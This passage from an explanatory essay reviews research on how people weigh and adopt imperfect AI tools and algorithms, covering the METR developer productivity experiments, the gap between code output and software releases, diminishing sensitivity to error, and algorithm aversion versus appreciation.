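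Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, then varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance, while one that was 60% reliable didn't. But people's use of the 60% aid came closest to the best possible, because the right strategy with a weak aid is to mostly disregard it, which they tended to do anyway. They also gave too little weight to the good aids, which kept them much further from the best possible performance. These experiments show that a user can waste much of a good tool's value by being sceptical of it, though they don't settle whether 70% is the right threshold.

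### Which tasks suit an unreliable chatbot?

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the chatbot produced plausible text without regard for truth. They said its mistakes were hard to spot because it was always convincing. They still thought it could be extremely useful for three kinds of task.

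One was work that the user can easily check, such as debugging, where a programmer can usually confirm a bug once someone points it out. Another was work where truth doesn't matter, such as fiction. A third was work for which the training data contains a source of truth, such as translation, since the web has many pages in more than one language. In the terms used above, debugging has a low c and a high d, fiction has an L near zero, and translation has a high p.

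They were much more doubtful about other uses. "For many applications, even a 10% failure rate is too high," they wrote. They thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. But by early 2026, half of US adults used chatbots and half had used AI to research a topic.

The forecast was wrong about everyday use, but the list of suitable tasks has held up better. The tools became much more accurate, and mistakes on many everyday questions turned out to do little harm. At a 10% failure rate, the bookkeeper benefits from using the chatbot without checking its answers unless an unnoticed error costs more than $880, nearly nine times the value of a right answer. Most errors in a recipe or a birthday message cost far less than that. Health questions are an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against using ChatGPT for them, but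 many people now ask it health questions anyway.

They also described a harm that the formulas above leave out because it falls on other people. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users of Stack Overflow posted thousands of incorrect answers they had generated with it. Posting an answer took seconds and could earn points, but experts had to read each one to find out it was wrong. The site banned answers generated with ChatGPT within a week. ChatGPT may have been useful to the people posting while making the site worse for everyone else.

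Programmers can, in theory, check AI-written code for bugs, but Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure whether this would be quicker than writing the code by hand. Finding out required timing programmers at work, because high scores on tests of the models couldn't settle the question. Narayanan later wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product is useful.

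### Do people know how much time AI saves them?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers estimated AI's effect on their working time before and after the experiment, and experts also made forecasts.

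| Effect of AI on time per task | Change |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had made them slower. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

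Part of the reason was the time spent checking the AI's work. According to Becker and colleagues, the developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning took 9% of their time on the tasks where they could use AI, not counting the time they spent writing requests and waiting. The developers also worked unusually well without AI because they knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. Someone new to the same code might have saved time with the same tools.

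The developers had some skill at estimating time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, so experience does little to correct a wrong belief about the difference. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have remembered easier work as faster work. If the work did take less effort, the tools could have been useful to the developers even while slowing them down. Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear.

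People can also underestimate what AI does for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In that trial, developers hired through a freelance website completed a standard task 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%. The task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of tests the developers could see, so checking took almost no effort. This is very different from ordinary software work, but it fits the formulas well.

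METR's result is from early 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since. A second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, suggested a speedup. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first experiment (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

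METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably too low, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

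The developers in this experiment seem to have known, to some extent, where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People need to know where AI will help to get value from a tool whose results vary widely, even if they misjudge its overall effect.

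### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of the time a tool saves can exaggerate how useful it is. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. That saves almost a week, but the benefit may be small because the dashboard wouldn't have been worth a week of work.

METR (2026) used this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used records of seven of its own staff working with a coding agent to estimate that the agent sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real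 gain, since people give the agent tasks that suit it and still have other work to do.

There are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures too. Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, around when METR measured a slowdown. They were different people answering a different question, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference gives some reason for caution. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's employees, who know about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group.

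The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries. Still, the refusals in the second experiment were real choices, and they suggest that these developers value the tools a great deal, regardless of how much time the tools measurably save.

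The gap between felt and measured gains appears across research on programmers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and sorted 167 results by how the researchers had measured them. Of the results based on developers' own impressions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures such as completion times or counts of finished work. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, since a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that it made no difference or that it did harm.

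Wittig and colleagues also reported eight results in which developers assessed the AI itself, mostly for accuracy. Five were negative, even though most results about productivity were positive. Eight is a small number, but surveys of the general public show the same combination of usefulness and doubt.

### From code to finished software

A tool can save time on one step without producing much more of what people ultimately want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

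| Output after adopting AI tools | Multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

These tools increased software releases by 30%, much less than they increased lines of code. Writing code is an early stage of making software, and people still have to review the changes, test them and decide what is fit to release. Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers attribute the gap to these human steps, which hadn't changed.

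Demirer and colleagues express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that extra code is worth little without extra people to deal with it. To see how strong the effect is, take a single stage of production in which code and human effort start with equal weight. If the supply of code grows x-fold while human effort stays fixed, output at that stage becomes:

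(0.5x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code, and by only 26% with an unlimited supply. Better models would help much more if their code needed less review, or if they could take over some of the later steps.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so developers may have adopted AI just as they started a burst of work. The researchers matched developers on their recent activity to reduce this problem, and they found no such jump in tests with other coding tools. The study also provides little evidence about the quality of the software.

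The researchers looked for signs of more useful software in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, sharply on some marketplaces, though they had changed little on one. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of them, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

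Download counts also exclude software that people make for themselves or their employers. If the bookkeeper had a chatbot write a small program to match payments to invoices, the program would never appear in an app store, but it could save her an hour every week.

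## Why people may prefer a chance of an exact answer to a smaller average error

The bookkeeper's calculation counted every loss in proportion to its size, but people don't always mind errors in that proportion. A weather forecast that is off by eight degrees may annoy someone about as much as one that is off by six. Someone who sees little difference between a bad error and a very bad one has less reason to avoid high-variance tools.

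A penalty function is a rule for how bad an error of each size is. A simple family of them is:

P(e) = e^α

Here e is the size of the error, whether the guess was too high or too low, and α controls how fast the penalty grows. An error of 8 is twice as bad as an error of 4 when α is 1, four times as bad when α is 2, and only about 1.4 times as bad when α is ½. If α is between 0 and 1, each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity to error. A forecaster's score is the sum of the penalties for each possible error, each multiplied by its probability, and a lower score is better.

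### How the penalty changes the best guess

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) gives the example of guessing the next number from a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common. The best guess depends on the penalty for errors.

| Penalty | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Square of the error (α = 2) | 3.2, the mean |
| Size of the error (α = 1) | 4, the median |
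| The same for every miss (α close to 0) | 5, the mode (most common number) |

When α is 1, raising the guess slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and farther from every outcome below it by the same amount. This reduces the average error until half the outcomes are on each side, so the best guess is the median. Squaring the errors gives distant outcomes more weight, so the low numbers pull the best guess down to 3.2. If every miss is equally bad, only the chance of being exact matters, so the best guess is 5, the most likely outcome.

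A guess of 3.2 can never be exactly right, because the generator produces only whole numbers. People with diminishing sensitivity to error should never make such a guess, since the first bit of error adds the most to their penalty and only guessing a possible outcome can avoid it. As α falls from 1, the best guess stays at 4 until α reaches about 0.22, then jumps to 5.

The same rules can reverse a choice between two tools. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know when a client will pay. One tool's forecast is always 4 days off, while the other's is exact half the time and 9 days off otherwise.

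| Average penalty | Always 4 days off | Exact or 9 days off |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the error | 2 | 1.5 |
| Size of the error | 4 | 4.5 |
| Square of the error | 16 | 40.5 |

The hit-or-miss tool has the larger average error, but it does better than the other tool under the square-root penalty and much worse under the squared one. The two tools tie when α is about 0.85, so even slightly diminishing sensitivity to error is enough to make the hit-or-miss tool more attractive. Two people could agree on every fact about these tools and still choose differently because they weigh large errors differently.

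### Why people turn down steady algorithms

Experts usually judge a forecasting algorithm by its average performance, while people without statistical training tend to count how often it is almost exactly right, according to *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025). In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that counting near-exact answers can lead people to reject the better forecaster. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people chose between methods by how likely each seemed to give a near-perfect answer. All else equal, people preferred the method whose performance varied more.

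Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Dietvorst works, describes one of the experiments, in which participants were willing to pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to models with the same average performance but a lower chance. The expected earnings were the same, so participants were paying extra just for the better chance of an exact answer.

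In other experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's on tasks that varied in how random they were. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its forecasts, like any forecaster's, were less likely to be exact when the outcomes were more random. Yet the more random the task, the more often participants chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised the algorithm was better on average. They believed their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

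In this research, human forecasters were more variable than the algorithm. Humans are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything," Dietvorst told the school. Wanting a chance of an exact answer may therefore be part of the reason for algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a better algorithm after seeing it err (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014).

Blackjack players, for example, can buy a card that lists the best move for every hand, but someone who follows it still loses about as many hands as they win. In a video for Chicago Booth, Dietvorst says that people therefore soon abandon the card, although they use calculators, which are always right. Better technology can't fix this, because no algorithm can predict the next card in a shuffled deck. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports that Dietvorst and Bharti draw the same conclusion about uncertain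 fields such as investing.

### What people guess when nothing is at stake

Dietvorst examined the preference more closely in 16 later studies, all with participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 250 people read about a type of flower with five petals, any number of which could have spots. They saw how many petals had spots on each of 35 flowers and predicted the number for the next one. The spot counts had the same mean, median and mode as the number generator's output, and 68% of participants guessed within half a petal of the mode.

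The result was similar with other topics. When people predicted the next star rating for a phone charger, 63% guessed close to the most common rating. 41% did so for a flight's departure time, which had many more possible values. Another study asked how many times a week an office worker bought lunch. The most common answers were 0 and 5, and 61% of participants guessed close to one of them, although the mean was 2.43.

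Participants also avoided guesses that could not come true. When a restaurant reviewer had given only whole-star ratings, 95% of people predicted a whole number. When all the past ratings had ended in a half, 86% predicted one that ended in a half.

Poor numeracy doesn't seem to explain the results. In the lunch study, 70% of people who got all three questions right on a short maths test guessed near a mode, compared with 33% of those who got none right, a group of only 15. In a separate study, participants only had to pick one of three models after seeing each one's prediction for the flower. Of these participants, 61% chose the model that predicted the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean.

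It is less clear that these people were weighing up errors. Someone asked "How many spotted petals will the next flower have?" may reasonably take this to mean the most likely number. Dietvorst acknowledges this possibility. The studies did not pay participants for good predictions, because any payment scheme would have favoured one guess over another. This also left participants free to decide what a good prediction was.

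Two studies avoided the problem by asking directly about errors of each size. In one, people imagined they had predicted five spotted petals and rated how happy they would be with their performance for each possible outcome. In the other, people rated how happy a man called Jim would be after betting that a die would land on 1. The table shows the average ratings from people who passed a comprehension check, on a nine-point scale where 0 is neutral.

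| Prediction off by | Flower | Die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.96 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −2.15 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −2.29 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −2.46 |
| 5 | −2.11 | −2.60 |

In the flower study, the first unit of error lowered happiness ratings by about 2.5 points and the last by about 0.5, as diminishing sensitivity predicts. The drop for the die is much sharper, but a bet on 1 loses whether the die lands on 2 or 6. The flower study is therefore better evidence about forecasts, where a near miss can still be useful. Most people in that study distinguished between several sizes of error, but 28% reported only one drop in happiness, almost always between no error and an error of one unit.

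Diminishing sensitivity to error has several possible causes. The difference between errors of 0 and 2 may look larger than the difference between errors of 20 and 22, or people may remember past forecasts only as right, close or wrong. People may also learn from winner-take-all contests that a near miss is worth little. Dietvorst suspects that several causes contribute and did not try to separate them.

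### What people choose when money is at stake

In each of the next experiments, about 500 participants watched two models make a series of predictions, then chose one of the models to make another prediction that determined their bonus. The table gives each model's average error in brackets.

| Model that was exact more often | Other model | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 8 times in 9, off by 9 once (1.0) | Off by 1 eight times, off by 8 once (1.8) | 87% |
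| Exact 6 times in 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 or 11 (2.3) | Never exact, off by between 1 and 7 (3.2) | 87% |
| Exact 2 times in 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 (4.8) | Always off by 1 (1.0) | 8% |

The bonuses in the first and third experiments gave participants the same expected earnings with either model. In the second, participants lost one cent for each unit of squared error. Most people still chose the model that was exact more often, even though this cost them about 6 cents on average.

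These results are weaker evidence that people value exactness than they might appear. In the first two experiments, the model that was exact more often also had the smaller average error, so someone who judged errors only by their size would have chosen it too. The choices show that people don't share the usual statistical preference for avoiding large errors, even when avoiding them would earn slightly more, but not that people would accept a larger average error for a better chance of being exact.

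The third experiment did offer that trade, and 92% of participants chose a model that was never exact over one that was exact a fifth of the time and far off otherwise. Under the power-function penalty, a participant would have chosen the occasionally exact model only with an α below about 0.13, so the result rules out only an extreme form of the preference. A tool that is occasionally excellent and otherwise poor won't necessarily appeal to many people.

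A fourth experiment compared two versions of a model with the same average error. Participants saw three input numbers and predicted the output of a "number machine". After each of 20 practice rounds, they saw the model's prediction and the right answer. For half the participants, the model was always off by 1. For the rest, it was exact half the time and off by 2 half the time. The bonus was $1 minus 10 cents per unit of error, so using either version's predictions would earn 90 cents on average.

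When participants chose between the model and their own prediction for the bonus round, 36% used the steady version of the model and 51% used the variable one. This is better evidence for the preference because the variable model had no advantage in average error or expected pay. The difference is only 15 percentage points, though, and a preference for exact answers can't easily explain why almost half the participants rejected a model that was exact half the time. Only 2% of participants had done better than the model, so some of those who rejected it must have overrated their own ability or wanted to make the prediction themselves.

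The flower guesses are also hard to reconcile with the third experiment if each person applies the same power function to both tasks. Guessing 5 for the flower requires an α below about 0.22, while choosing the model that is always off by 1 requires an α above about 0.13. Since 68% guessed 5 and 92% chose that model, at least 60% of people would need an α between about 0.13 and 0.22. It seems more plausible that people name the most likely outcome when they guess but pay more attention to the size of errors when they choose a tool. Dietvorst uses the power function only as an illustration and does not claim that people's penalties follow it.

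### Comparing a tool with a goal

People may also reject a useful tool because they judge it against the wrong standard. *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points (2016)* proposes that people use their existing forecasting method by default and then decide whether to switch. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst found that they ask whether the algorithm would meet a performance goal, when they should ask whether it would do better than human judgement. In one study, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed it would beat their own.

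Suppose the bookkeeper wants payment forecasts that are right to within a day 90% of the time. Her own are that close 40% of the time, and a tool's 60%. The tool falls short of her goal, but if she rejects it for that reason, she is left with her own forecasts, which fall further short.

A goal can still be the right standard when the user can choose to do nothing. If a forecast has to be right 90% of the time to be worth acting on, and neither the bookkeeper's forecasts nor the tool's are that accurate, she should ignore both. But she has to decide how much cash to keep in the bank, so for that decision she needs the better of the two.

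People seem to set high standards for human experts as well. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions such as whether an offender would commit another crime. On average, people would accept mistakes in only 5% to 7% of cases, although they expected algorithms to make them in roughly 20% to 30%. Their answers about human experts were not consistently different. If experts also fall short of this standard, they still have an advantage over the algorithm because they already do the job and are kept by default.

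This could help explain why someone who uses a chatbot every day still calls it unreliable. They may be comparing it with a goal when asked whether they trust it, and with their alternatives when deciding whether to use it. For someone who now asks a chatbot first, it may even have become the default.

### Do the results apply to chatbots?

If people like variable performance, that preference could draw them to chatbots, even though it counted against algorithms in the 2020 research. A chatbot is often the more variable option, and many requests, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, have a completely right answer. MSI's *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* suggests that generative AI's success in writing and art may make people more willing to use algorithms. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think machine-learning systems more likely to give near-perfect answers because such systems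 can improve, but he had not tested this.

The experiments used models that predicted single numbers, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference. A payment forecast can be 4 or 9 days off, but there is no obvious way to measure how far off an email is. People who judge a chatbot by how many of its answers are wrong are counting errors rather than measuring their size. Rebitschek and colleagues asked about error counts and reported no sign of diminishing sensitivity, but this result is hard to interpret because they also found that each additional expected error raised the number people would accept by less.

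People might also choose a hit-or-miss chatbot simply to save time. Suppose one chatbot's emails always need 4 minutes of corrections, while another's are perfect half the time and otherwise need 9 minutes. If the bookkeeper can write the email herself in 6 minutes, she should discard the second chatbot's bad drafts and start again. She then spends an average of 3 minutes per email, compared with 4 using the first chatbot. The second chatbot is better for her even though she places no special value on exactness and counts every minute equally, because discarding a bad draft limits the time she can lose to it.

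This works only if she can recognise a hopeless draft quickly. Assuming she can tell at once that a good draft is fine, the advantage is gone if spotting a bad one takes more than 2 minutes. Her choice of chatbot wouldn't show whether she had diminishing sensitivity to error or was just good at spotting bad drafts.

The experiments also asked people to choose a method for one prediction, whereas many people use a chatbot several times a day. Dietvorst suggests that people may care more about average error when they consider many predictions together. Someone forecasting 200 payments for an annual budget might choose the tool with the smaller average error, even if they would choose the one more likely to be exactly right for a single invoice.

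The preference becomes dangerous when large errors do much more harm than small ones. The largest bonus in Dietvorst's paid experiments was $1.21, so even the worst prediction cost very little. The bookkeeper's firm has more to lose. If a large client's payment arrives 4 days later than forecast, the firm might get by on its overdraft, but a 9-day delay could leave it unable to pay wages. If she chooses the hit-or-miss tool because it is exact half the time, she also accepts a 50% chance of a 9-day error on every forecast.

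## How people judge a machine's mistakes and a person's

People may react differently to an error depending on whether a person or a machine made it. Someone who tries a new route to work and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off. If a GPS had suggested the route, many people would be reluctant to use the GPS the next time traffic was bad. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey use this example in *Algorithm Aversion* to explain why people reject algorithms that forecast better than humans do. They propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

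### The original experiments

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with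 $1.38 for their own.

Another experiment repeated this, with people choosing between the model and an earlier participant. In two more, run online, people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Only one forecast counted towards the bonus, which was $1 for an exact answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

Across these experiments, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model, while most who had seen its forecasts chose the human. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce the share choosing the human. The last column of the table compares people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's.

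| Experiment | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | 23 percentiles | 27 percentiles | about 40 points |
| Students, model or another person | 23 percentiles | 27 percentiles | about 24 points |
| Airlines, model or self (410 people) | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
| Airlines, repeat (1,036 people) | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 16 points |

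These falls are estimates calculated from the paper's significance tests, assuming that about half of the people compared chose the model. A less even split would make the falls slightly smaller.

Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even those who saw it do better were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets, and they were averse to the model under three different payment rules. The fewest people chose the model when any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result earned the bonus, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts.

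### Does confidence fall faster after a machine's error?

After making their choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). These are the averages from the first experiment.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

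People's confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its errors, while their confidence in themselves fell by less than a tenth of a point after they saw their own. Seeing the model err significantly reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that compared the groups. Seeing the human err had a significant effect only when the human was another participant, which suggests that people are more forgiving of themselves than of strangers.

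Loss of confidence only partly explains why people chose the human. Seeing the model err removed its advantage, leaving people about equally confident in the model and the human. But most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so they must have preferred the human for some other reason too.

It is also unclear whether people learned more from the model's errors than from their own. In the repeat of the airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. The real figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations fell by about half, so on this measure people responded equally to both kinds of error. Expectations of the model fell by more states simply because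 they started higher.

Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can expect to learn from their own errors while the model keeps repeating its errors. If the belief were true, it could justify the different reactions, because a forecaster who will improve may be worth keeping after a bad start.

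In every group, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. This conflicts with the idea that people keep their own forecasts because they think those are more likely to be exactly right. In the repeat airline experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst's later research on diminishing sensitivity to error found that on highly random tasks, people thought the human was more likely to make a perfect prediction, so the wish for an exact answer may matter only on some tasks.

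### How large the error is

Later experiments suggest that people compare a machine's error with the error they expect from a human. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human forecaster's got larger. An AI could perform worse than people had expected of it without putting them off, as long as its error was no larger than what they expected from a human.

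Suppose the bookkeeper expects the software's payment forecasts to be off by 2 days and her own to be off by 5. If the software is off by 4 days, she will be disappointed but should still use it, and according to this research she probably would. If it is off by 6 days, she has a good reason to go back to her own forecasts.

In another version of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants who learned that the AI and the human had made equal errors in the past did not abandon the AI. The paper concludes that people were rationally updating their view of which forecaster was better. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where most people saw the model do better and many still rejected it. One possible reason is that the students' results were very hard to predict. Someone watching 15 forecasts might not notice that one forecaster's average error is 23 percentiles and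 the other's is 27, but would notice that both are often badly wrong. The falls in the table were smaller for airlines, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's, but the payment rules and participants also differed.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also challenges the original explanation. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin tested it on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients and found the opposite asymmetry. Patients make these decisions repeatedly and have a strong interest in getting them right, so they may judge a single bad recommendation against a long record.

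People may also be harsh on humans who make bad enough mistakes. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman study errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognise, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. If people avoid both humans and machines that make such errors, part of the apparent prejudice against machines is a reaction to the type of error.

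### When people prefer a machine's advice

In the original experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that the experiments therefore don't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though they are often cited as proof of it. The paper's own experiments tested how people respond to the same advice when only its label changes.

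In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that this number was the average of other people's estimates, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

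The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's. Even 0.45 was probably too low, since the average of 415 guesses is usually much more accurate than one person's guess.

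Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted whom someone would find attractive. They also asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The original experiments fit this pattern, since people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. Some of what looks like aversion to machines may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment, which would make people reject human advice as well.

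Professional forecasters in national security relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and this reduced their accuracy, though experts can have good reasons to overrule an algorithm.

This is consistent with the finding that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, because participants in the weight experiment never saw the algorithm's advice turn out to be wrong. People trying a chatbot for the first time haven't seen it make mistakes either, but they soon do.

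### Which tasks people leave to AI

Whether people favour AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't require attention to a particular person's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each task on both points. People prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting.

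Where both conditions held, the average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of humans (0.37 to 0.63). Both effects are measured in standard deviations of people's responses. If separate groups rated a human and an AI and the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would put the human's average rating above about 69% of the AI's ratings.

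A supplementary analysis for *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the tasks at the middle rating on each point. Positive numbers indicate a preference for AI.

| Rating of AI's capability | Less need for personal attention | More need for personal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People did not prefer AI for tasks that seemed to require personal attention, even when it was good at them. But the results varied greatly even within each group of tasks. Where people preferred AI on average, the researchers estimated that 80% of similar studies would have true effects between −0.26 and 0.66, a range that includes mild aversion. Ratings of how analytical or emotional the tasks were did not significantly predict appreciation of AI, so the results did not support the idea that people prefer AI for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones.

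Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, and in countries with low unemployment. It was also stronger in studies where each person judged either the AI or the human, not both. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Because the studies differ in many other ways, these comparisons are weak evidence about causes. The unemployment result, for example, may be due to other differences between countries.

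Appreciation was also stronger in people's statements than in their behavior. The pattern is usually reversed with chatbots, which many people use while saying they don't trust them. But the experiments offered a human alternative, which chatbot users may not have.

Researchers in this area use "aversion" loosely. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes rejecting an algorithm that performs better from preferring a human without knowing which performs better. The combined effects include both, so they don't show how often people are making a mistake.

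The effects may also be out of date. The newest articles in the analysis are from 2022, so its participants had almost no experience with ChatGPT. Another review of two decades of experiments, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a smaller average effect of 0.21 against AI. It describes people's resistance to AI as changing rapidly, depending on context, and often resulting from how researchers study it.

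### Why control matters

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose between its forecasts and their own. Some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

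| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| **Laboratory (288 people)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| **Online (816 people)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

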